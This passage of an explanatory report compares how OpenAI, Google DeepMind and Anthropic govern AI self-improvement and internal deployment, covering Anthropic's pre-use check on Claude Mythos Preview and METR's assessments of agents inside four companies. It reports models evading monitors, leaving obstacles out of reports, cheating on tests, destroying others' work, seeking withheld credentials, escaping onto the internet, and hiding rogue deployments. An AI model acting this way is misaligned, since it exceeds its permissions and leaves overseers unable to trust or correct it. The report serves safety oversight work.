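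If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This rule applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework does not define the Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

The framework covers agents used only internally, if those agents are significant and substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI also tests a version of a model during training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Outsiders may not learn the results, because OpenAI promises to publish them only for "major deployments".

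OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

### How OpenAI rated its 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first three models below. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the other two models' ratings from OpenAI's November card.

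| Model | Release in 2026 | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Critical | Below High |

OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra's research ability with five sets of tasks. Astra had to find bugs in real OpenAI experiments, write fast low-level code for the company's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within five hours on one chip, and compete on 72 data science problems.

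The debugging test contains 41 problems that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. In some of them, the model must discover misaligned behaviour without a hint about what to look for. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay experiments, and because it expects models to master this skill before others that matter for research. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41. It did clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but fell below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

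With only 41 problems, each additional success raises the score by 2.4 percentage points. If the problems were a random sample of research bugs, a score of 78% would be consistent with a true success rate from about 63% to 88%. The test is useful for showing large improvements between models, but less useful for deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold.

OpenAI defines High by a model's impact on its researchers, which depends on how much they use the model and for what, whereas a debugging test measures only what the model can do. A company could therefore have a model that passes the test but has no impact because nobody uses it, or one that does a great deal of research despite failing the test.

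Three days after the system card, OpenAI published evidence about impact in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on the publication, gives some of OpenAI's figures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 working days for each day a human researcher worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

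If an agent's working day were worth as much as an engineer's, every researcher would already have had the equivalent of three assistants, and OpenAI would have been past the High threshold in August. An agent's day is probably worth less, because agents can run for hours without producing anything useful, and OpenAI found that people still had to step in on complex tasks. Planning, such as deciding what to study or when to stop, made up only a small part of what agents did. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had more computing power. These figures do not prove that OpenAI rated Astra too low, but they come closer to measuring what the definition describes than the debugging score does.

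Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High and called it the first model that it was "deploying externally" at that level, so a model used only inside the company may have reached High earlier. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting the rating "rather than dodging", but doubts that its safeguards would be enough in the cases that matter most. In some tests the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. These traits are worrying in a research assistant because staff who rely on its reports without checking the work would not learn what had gone wrong.

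OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published the day after the release, covers a wider range of measurements. It reports how researchers divide their time, what they think of AI tools, how many experiments they run, and OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index that METR used at Anthropic. Regular reports of this kind would let outsiders compare a High rating with what happens inside the company.

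### What "halt" has meant in practice

No OpenAI model has a Critical rating for self-improvement, but the company's first Critical rating in cybersecurity suggests how it might handle one. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped onto the open internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts wondered whether the escape had already met the definition of Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if it had not, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

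OpenAI soon concluded that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach Critical. It encrypted the model's saved versions, restricted access to them, and began monitoring everything the model did with tools, using a system that alerts people who can stop the work. The monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and restricted it for an initial period before letting staff use it widely as a coding agent. It paused any noncompliant work until it complied. By early September, OpenAI's leadership had decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company released the model.

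The "halt" was therefore a pause in some of the work, and it ended when OpenAI judged its own safeguards good enough. That may have been reasonable, and the safeguards were the strongest internal ones OpenAI had yet described and took effect before release. But OpenAI wrote the standard, assessed the model against it and had a product waiting to be released. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as its rules were starting to have practical effect.

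Astra's cybersecurity rating, combined with its ability to act autonomously, triggered the internal safeguards. Its research ability did not, although OpenAI wanted to use Astra for research. This has made little practical difference so far, because OpenAI's best models for research have also been its best at hacking. The two skills overlap, since both involve finding faults in large bodies of code. A model specialised in designing training methods, for example, might be good at research without being good at hacking.

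### Google DeepMind's two research levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Two of them concern AI research. The framework's security levels come from RAND's five-level scale.

| Level | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 | Google has used it to accelerate AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
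| Automation level 1 | It can do all the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Level 4 |

A model can meet the acceleration level only after people have used it and progress has sped up, which makes it a lagging trigger. The automation level, like the substitution route in Anthropic's policy, depends on what the model could do, but it sets a stricter condition on cost. A model that did a team's work at four times the price would not meet it, although a company short of researchers might be willing to pay that much.

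Google recommends less security for acceleration because it expects the speedup to come from many models built into the company's workflows, so a thief who stole one model's weights would get only part of it. The theft of a model that can replace a research team would be more dangerous, since anyone with enough computing power could use it to develop much stronger systems quickly.

These security recommendations are for the whole field, and Google leaves itself room to depart from them. It can accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models to the same degree. For level 4, Google stresses that all frontier developers must adopt the measures together. Anthropic makes the same collective-action argument, which has the same weakness in both cases because each company can use the others' inaction to justify its own.

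Google also explains how it would know that a model had reached a research level. When a company tests for weapons knowledge, it must allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw out dangerous abilities. Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to automate AI research, so it may use its own record of progress as evidence, along with test scores. This avoids some of the mismatch in OpenAI's approach, but outsiders cannot see the record.

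### What Google requires before internal use

For dangers such as biological weapons, Google requires safeguards on a model's use only when it deploys the model externally. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own staff. At the research levels, the model itself may be the danger and its most sensitive work takes place inside the company, so the rules also apply to "high-risk internal deployments", which include using a model to automate AI research or to build internal security infrastructure.

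Before such a deployment, Google follows three steps:

1. It develops safeguards, such as limits on what the model can access, monitoring, audits and alignment training, and tests whether the model could get round them.
2. It writes a safety case, taking into account how the model tends to behave and any past incidents.
3. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The deployment cannot begin until it does.

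Google first extended safety case reviews to internal use in version 3.0, in September 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* described the rule as covering "large-scale" internal deployments. Version 3.1 instead applies to high-risk deployments, defined by what the model does. This fits the danger better, because ten researchers who let a model run their experiments could create more risk than ten thousand employees who use it to summarise meetings.

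The weak point is timing, because Google commits to a full capability assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally but sets no equivalent deadline for internal use. Staff could therefore use a model for research before anyone had established that it had reached a level requiring review. Google narrows this gap by checking various versions of a model for large jumps in capability after training, and by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below each critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) also states that the company applies safeguards before models reach the critical levels, as part of ordinary development.

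Version 3.1 added an earlier level that does not depend on research ability. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if it finds the risk unacceptable. Uncertainty about a model is therefore enough to require action, as it was under Anthropic's policy before February 2026. However, Google can accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to be inclined to misbehave, and such judgements become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

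Google's commitments on disclosure are weaker than OpenAI's. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The framework would therefore not oblige Google to tell anyone about a model at the acceleration level if the company considered its risks under control.

### One model that doubles the pace

Suppose a company gives a new model to all its researchers in January. Over the following months, progress becomes twice as fast as it was in 2024, mostly because of the model. People still choose the research questions and judge the results, and the model cannot replace any team. It is only moderately good at hacking, so the cybersecurity rules do not apply. This model would be close to Anthropic's doubling threshold.

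| Stage | Under OpenAI's framework | Under Google's framework |
|---|---|---|
| January: staff receive the model | Probably High: security controls | No research level yet; possibly monitoring, if the model could evade basic oversight |
| Summer: the company sees that its pace has doubled | Nothing new | Probably the acceleration level: security level 3, a safety case, and approval for high-risk internal use |
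| Later: the pace reaches five times that of 2024 and stays there | Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Nothing new, unless the model can now replace a team |

OpenAI would probably act first, because its tests can show that a model has reached High before the model has changed the pace of research. But OpenAI would add little beyond security measures. When the pace doubled, a new generation would take 10 weeks, well above the four weeks OpenAI gives for Critical. Staff would have half as long to examine each model as in 2024, but the self-improvement category would require no additional response.

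Google would act later than OpenAI but do more, since its safety case would address the possibility that the model is misaligned. By the time the model reached the critical level, though, researchers would have been using it for months. Much of Google's research would depend on it, and refusing approval would disrupt that work. Google could avoid this by treating an alert threshold as seriously as the critical level itself. The framework allows that, but it also allows Google to respond to an alert by moving the threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable.

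If the pace of AI progress kept rising, OpenAI's framework would eventually require a halt, while Google's would not, however fast progress became. Google makes further development conditional on adequate security, but not on the safety case, which concerns deployment. A company that wanted both early and strong action would need OpenAI's early test, Google's review of internal use, and another threshold somewhere between two and five times the old pace.

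### Disputes over who judges and what rivals do

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, objects that the company certifies itself. According to the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, outside organisations tested its biological and cybersecurity capabilities but not self-improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, the card lists assessments of biology by SecureBio and hacking by Irregular, but OpenAI ran the research tests itself. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because OpenAI has a large commercial interest in continuing development. It also questions what "superhuman" means for a research scientist, since models already surpass people at some narrow tasks.

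OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation when the company thinks a model warrants deeper testing and an evaluator is "available and feasible". OpenAI would not want to share the real experiments used in the debugging test, but this obstacle can be overcome. METR has examined AI agents used inside both OpenAI and Google, and it saw confidential data at Anthropic. An evaluator could also check OpenAI's scoring without publishing the problems.

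Google faces a similar complaint. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the April 2026 version of the framework an improvement overall, especially for its earlier warning levels and stronger security, but finds that the new governance section is thin and leaves too much to internal judgement. That section refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the body that approves a high-risk internal deployment. OpenAI at least identifies who makes that decision and who can overturn it. Google answers the broader criticism by saying that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of risk assessment is immature. That is true, but the subjectivity is also a reason for someone outside Google to check the assessments.

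The other dispute is over how OpenAI may respond to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which allowed it to consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Some commended OpenAI for publishing the framework voluntarily. OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

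These conditions are easier to apply to products than to internal research models. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can test a rival's public model, but it has no reliable way to learn how the rival protects a model that only the rival's researchers use.

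## Claude Mythos Preview and the 24-hour check before internal use

For 24 hours in February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of its own agentic tools, in which a model runs commands and edits files by itself, while a team looked for signs of misalignment. Anthropic had never done this before. Apollo Research had called for tests of this kind in April 2025. Some months after Anthropic's check, OpenAI similarly restricted its own staff's use of GPT-6 Astra.

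### How the check worked

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes an earlier practice in which the company tested each model during training and let staff use a snapshot (a saved version of a model still in training) as soon as those tests suggested it was ready. Staff could also run the snapshot in coding tools that need little human approval.

Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried it might damage the company's own systems. This was a judgement about one model, and Anthropic mentions no test score or other threshold that set off the check.

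Only a small group could use the model during the 24 hours. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. Anthropic names eight of these, listed below, and the right-hand column gives the likely purpose of each.

| Assessment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A large automated audit, in which another AI system plays the user | Misbehaviour across many situations |
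| The same audit with the model's internal signs of recognising a test suppressed | Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test |
| Tests of skills useful for evading safeguards | Whether monitoring would catch a misaligned model |
| Checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities | Hidden abilities |
| Tests of reasoning without written steps | How much planning a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss |
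| A replay of a week of real requests from staff to coding agents | Behaviour on the company's own work |
| A review of the model's recent behaviour in training | Bad habits that might carry over to real tasks |
| Attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its weights or vital cryptographic keys | Willingness to help with theft |

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which Anthropic's research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. Apollo Research had wanted an oversight board, preferably of outsiders, to make such decisions. Research leaders probably understand a new model better than a board would, but they also gain the most from using it.

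The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. In one test, it received malicious instructions and revealed them to the user instead of following them.

Other results were less reassuring. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It sometimes made up steps it had not carried out, or knowingly submitted incorrect mathematical proofs. Anthropic could still detect this, but the model's competence made it harder.

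### What happened in internal use

Staff began using the model widely on 24 February, and Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test run, and it shut down every similar run on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website, which the user had not wanted. Early versions also looked for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done.

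Such behaviour was rare. Anthropic's software for reviewing finished work found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved early versions. Anthropic changed the model's training in response and considers the final version much better, though not entirely free of the problem.

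Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned task by unwanted means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. If so, the team was right in February that the model had no coherent misaligned goals. But that finding gave little protection, because a model can do serious damage by carrying out an ordinary request recklessly.

There had been some warning during training, when the model occasionally got round network restrictions and used the internet to take shortcuts. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic noticed loosely similar behaviour at the time but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. The company admits it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff, and says a surprise like this "sets a concerning precedent".

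Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that point, but also says it probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Both can be true, because people give a better model harder work and supervise it less. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one but does four times as many unsupervised tasks, it will cause twice as many incidents.

Anthropic compares Claude Mythos Preview to an expert mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's because the expert leads them on harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili reject this comparison in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). They argue that climbers choose their guide and their mountain, while most people are more like passengers on an aircraft with AI as its engine. Their objection is especially strong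 for internal deployment, where the company chooses the risk and outsiders may not know about the model.

### Why a day of testing was not enough

Anthropic gives three reasons why the check did not reveal the most worrying behaviour. First, the automated audit could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, where the company most feared trouble, and the worst behaviour was so rare that finding it would have taken a great many such sessions. Second, the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of the whole company's work. Third, the team had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

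A larger group of users is much more likely to encounter a rare failure. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 working sessions. If 20 testers each run ten sessions in a day, they have about a 2% chance of seeing it. If 2,000 employees do the same, the chance is about 86%. The testers would need 100 days to run as many sessions as the employees run in one.

The company limits access because the model might be dangerous, but limited access also makes rare dangers hard to find. Once the company opens access, it is likely to discover them quickly and on its real systems.

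Anthropic replayed a week's worth of old requests, which is one way to get variety without the danger. However, a recorded session follows an older model's choices, so it can show how the new model responds at a given point but is less useful for showing where a long series of the new model's own actions would lead. Anthropic has since said it is investing in tests that run inside the real software its agents use, which should help.

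Opening access in stages, as in the hypothetical case under Apollo Research's rules, also eases the conflict. If all staff can use the model for ordinary coding but only a few have wider permissions, the company will find many everyday failures at lower risk. Ordinary coding use would not show how the model behaves with wider permissions, so the company would still have to extend those cautiously.

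Verma and Tkeshelashvili similarly think that testing before use is necessary but that control should centre on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident response plans and repeated decisions about whether the model may continue. They also doubt how far tests can be trusted when models may recognise that they are being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was being tested. Given its other evidence, Anthropic thinks this rate is low enough for the tests to give a reasonable picture.

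Anthropic says the February check fell short because it included too few long sessions, too little variety and too little time, so test recognition does not seem to be the cause. Test recognition could matter more for later models. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a longer check will not help unless it is also more realistic.

Relying more on live monitoring also has a weakness, because much of Anthropic's monitoring was "offline", with software reviewing the work after the model had finished it. That was good enough for the incidents with Mythos Preview, because the company could restart test runs and retrain the model. It would help less against a model that had quietly damaged its successor's training data.

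Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows that this concern is realistic. By April, staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and training other models, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried Anthropic, including poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic concluded that limits on the model's access were not enough on their own to rule out any of these dangers. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", largely because it had found no dangerous goals in the model and had monitoring and security measures in place.

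The check delayed wide internal use by only one day. It might have stopped a model that would readily steal its own weights, and it did reveal milder forms of the dishonesty that appeared later. Anthropic still thinks the check was worth doing and promised to repeat it for future models. Passing it is not evidence that a model is safe for every internal use.

### The risk report published on the same day

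Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy on 24 February, the day Mythos Preview went into wide internal use. It also published its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, in which the most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, which is weaker than Mythos Preview. After the dates became public in April, readers asked why the report had left out Mythos Preview.

Under version 3.0, a risk report must cover every model publicly deployed when the report appears. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model "could pose significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". The rule sets no deadline for that determination.

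In Anthropic's defence, the team had just found no coherent misaligned goals, and the serious incidents had not yet happened. But the rule requires only that a model *could* pose significant extra risks. Anthropic had almost certainly considered that possibility, because it had been worried enough about this model's potential risks to create a new check for it. The April system card also describes risk reports as covering "all of our models at the time of publication". By that description, the February report should have included Mythos Preview.

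Some readers suspected that Anthropic had chosen the date to keep the model out of the report. Others replied that a company with that aim would have waited until 25 February to begin internal use. The dates alone are not enough to establish Anthropic's motive. But anyone who read the February report learned about the risks of Opus 4.6 just as staff were moving to a much stronger model, and Anthropic did not publish its assessment of that model's risks until 42 days later.

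Readers also asked whether the same internal use would have violated the old policy, which Anthropic replaced that day. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was becoming hard to rule out that even Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job. If Anthropic could not rule this out for Mythos Preview, the old policy would have required an affirmative case about the risks of misalignment. The April risk update included much of what that case would have covered, but by then staff had been using the model for six weeks.

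Anthropic published that update because it was giving the model to outside partners. Anthropic says it must publish a discussion of how a model changes the analysis in its last risk report if it releases a model significantly more capable than those the report covered. Under that wording, the duty begins with release, so Anthropic could wait until the next periodic report to discuss a model it uses only internally.

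The next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), did include internal models. It has a section on its coverage of unreleased models and lists coverage dates among the changes to the policy. Mowshowitz explains that a report now covers events up to about a month before publication, so the August report describes the situation on 15 July.

A fixed date removes doubt about which models existed "at the time of publication", but a report can then be a month out of date on the day it appears. Mowshowitz says the delay would have seemed fine a year earlier. A company could fix this by publishing a short supplement whenever staff begin using a clearly stronger model, even if the full report comes out only a few times a year.

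### Checks on later models

In April, Anthropic said it planned to improve on the first check by rehearsing the tests on an earlier snapshot, so that technical problems would not use up the time available for the real check, and by running more of the tests inside the tools its staff used. By August, the one-off check had become an established procedure, and Anthropic's risk report had a section on it under the name "pre-internal-deployment review process".

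*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from the report's internal version, so they could judge Anthropic's account of its precautions but could not test the precautions themselves. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, checks before internal use will have to improve considerably as models become more capable.

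Such checks also come too late for anything a model does during training or testing. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. In three incidents, they hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until the events at OpenAI that summer prompted it to review its records. Relying on monitoring is therefore also risky, because even records of serious incidents don't help until a person or software examines them.

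According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused its riskier training environments for unreleased models for several weeks and added software to monitor them. It then resumed most of this training, but kept some environments closed until people could review them or better monitoring was ready. It also extended offline monitoring to most other staff use of advanced agents and began building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

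That last measure deals with a problem that checking the model cannot solve. The same model may be reasonably safe in a monitored coding tool and much less safe in a script an employee wrote in a hurry, so a company that has approved a model still needs to know where its staff are running it.

Anthropic's monitoring continued to find problems in later models, including rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But a procedure that approves models with a low rate of such behaviour will still allow some of it during internal use.

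### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company said it did not plan to release its next restricted model, an internal model it called Model 2, although it was not slowing development in general. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

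*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online analysis of the August report, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "overall slightly more capable" than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capabilities index, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The gap was much wider on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2, which Anthropic kept to itself, was therefore especially good at the work that drives the research feedback loop.

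Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal tasks, considered it too dangerous to release, or feared that releasing it would help competitors. Whatever the reason, a rule that took effect only at release would never have applied to it.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models far more powerful than the public ones and said the companies had found them hard to contain or control, even in internal tests.

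According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Axios story, employees were debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

If a company keeps a model internal, criminals cannot buy access to it, and the company can monitor everyone who uses it. For a model that is very good at hacking, this may prevent most of the harm that customers would otherwise do. Competitors also learn less from a model they cannot use.

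A model used only internally can still cause harm through its own actions, be stolen, or be misused by employees. According to Mills, Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its experience with Mythos Preview supports this. The few dozen significant incidents all happened in internal deployment, while small trials with outside partners produced no reports of serious ones. The comparison is not entirely fair, because staff used the model far more and Anthropic monitored them more closely. Even so, declining to sell the model to the public would not have prevented any of those incidents.

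An internal-only policy could increase some risks. A company that doesn't sell its best model has more reason to recover the cost by using it intensively for research. That would give the model wider access and make staff more reliant on it. Fewer outsiders could find its faults. The public might also underestimate how far AI had advanced, as happened for six weeks with Mythos Preview.

Selling narrower products would bring in some revenue and outside scrutiny, but the company would still be using the full model internally. Only the third option, to stop training more powerful models, would limit how dangerous internal models could become. Even then, staff could keep giving existing models more access and responsibility, so the company would still need to check each new use.

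## METR's assessments of AI agents used inside four companies

Anthropic designed and ran its 24-hour check and judged the results itself. In early 2026, METR piloted another kind of trigger, in which outsiders assess a whole company on a set date, regardless of which models it has built or released. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

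### How the pilot worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write out before answering. It also gave METR confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company's AI was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which confidential details METR could publish, it wrote a public report covering all four.

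80,000 Hours' video explainer *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says one reason to assess companies as well as models is that the same model can be dangerous at one company and harmless at another, because its opportunity to do harm depends on the company's permissions and monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of companies much more promising for judging misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its release.

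Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company eight days into the assessment period, six weeks before announcing it. An assessment tied to the model's release would have come too late to cover those six weeks. METR does not say whether it tested this model.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The definition includes agents that stay on the company's computers and have no plan to seize power, such as an agent that secretly starts extra copies of itself on the company's chips to finish an experiment. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

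METR assessed means, the harmful actions agents can take, using six sets of standard tests, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. Where agents could easily check their progress, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours cites the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which was given $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four attempts.

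Motive is whether agents might attempt such actions. METR judged this mainly from real incidents and from cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another test, the model needed an outside AI service whose account had run out of credit, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead.

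An agent that is short of computing power could have a similar reason to start a rogue deployment. This motive is weaker than the one in Apollo Research's loss-of-control scenario, because an agent that is only trying to finish a task has little reason to keep the deployment running afterwards. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

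Opportunity is whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had gaps.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. An agent could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

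Some of this protection could disappear quickly. Suppose that keeping a deployment hidden takes 50 steps and a single mistake exposes it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of staying hidden. At 99% the chance is about 61%, and at 99.9% it is about 95%. This example simplifies the real task by treating the steps as independent, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can greatly increase the chance of staying hidden. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

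### Assessment by the calendar

A fixed schedule keeps a company from putting off an assessment by interpreting its own tests favourably, but it can leave long gaps. METR published its report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. If the next period ran from 16 November to 16 December and publication again took nine weeks, a model that staff began using on 17 March 2026 would first appear in a public report in February 2027, eleven months later. By METR's forecast, the first report would have been out of date for much of that time.

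More frequent assessments would shorten the gap but cost more. A company could also commission an extra assessment whenever staff begin using a clearly stronger model. But someone would have to decide which models count as clearly stronger, and the fixed schedule was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

The pilot's trigger also led only to an assessment. METR could publish its conclusions but could not make a company restrict a model or improve its monitoring.

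### The October review of Anthropic's misalignment case

In October 2026, METR published a review of the case Anthropic made in its own August report that the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings was low. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

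Anthropic based its case on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that is present in everything they do. Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such a misalignment. METR doubts that Anthropic can rule out misalignment, and a reader who agrees must therefore rely heavily on the claim about covert capabilities.

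An example with invented numbers shows what happens when that claim fails. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model could do catastrophic harm covertly, a 10% chance that it is misaligned enough to try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. If these chances are independent, the overall risk is 0.25%. If a stronger model raises the first figure to 90% and the other two stay the same, the risk becomes 4.5%, eighteen times as high, even though the company's alignment training and monitoring are as good as before.

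### Relying on limited abilities

METR had accepted a similar argument a year earlier. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. Even when such an argument is sound, it may not hold for the next model. Anthropic's August report described the situation on 15 July, METR published its review on 20 October, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 twenty days later.

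A company that relies on its models' limited abilities for safety therefore needs to test each clearly stronger model before staff use it widely. It also needs to prepare other safeguards while the tests still show a comfortable margin, because if it waits until the last limit is gone, it will already need those safeguards when it starts work on them.

The tests must also be able to detect that loss. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that these might change suddenly as models grow. Even skills that models display openly have become difficult to track. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

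Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy on automated research has not counted doubtful cases as threshold crossings. Under such a rule, worse tests make it easier to keep believing that a model's capabilities are limited.

### How far the pilot depended on goodwill

METR discloses the compromises it made to get the four companies to take part. Any of them could have withdrawn silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw.

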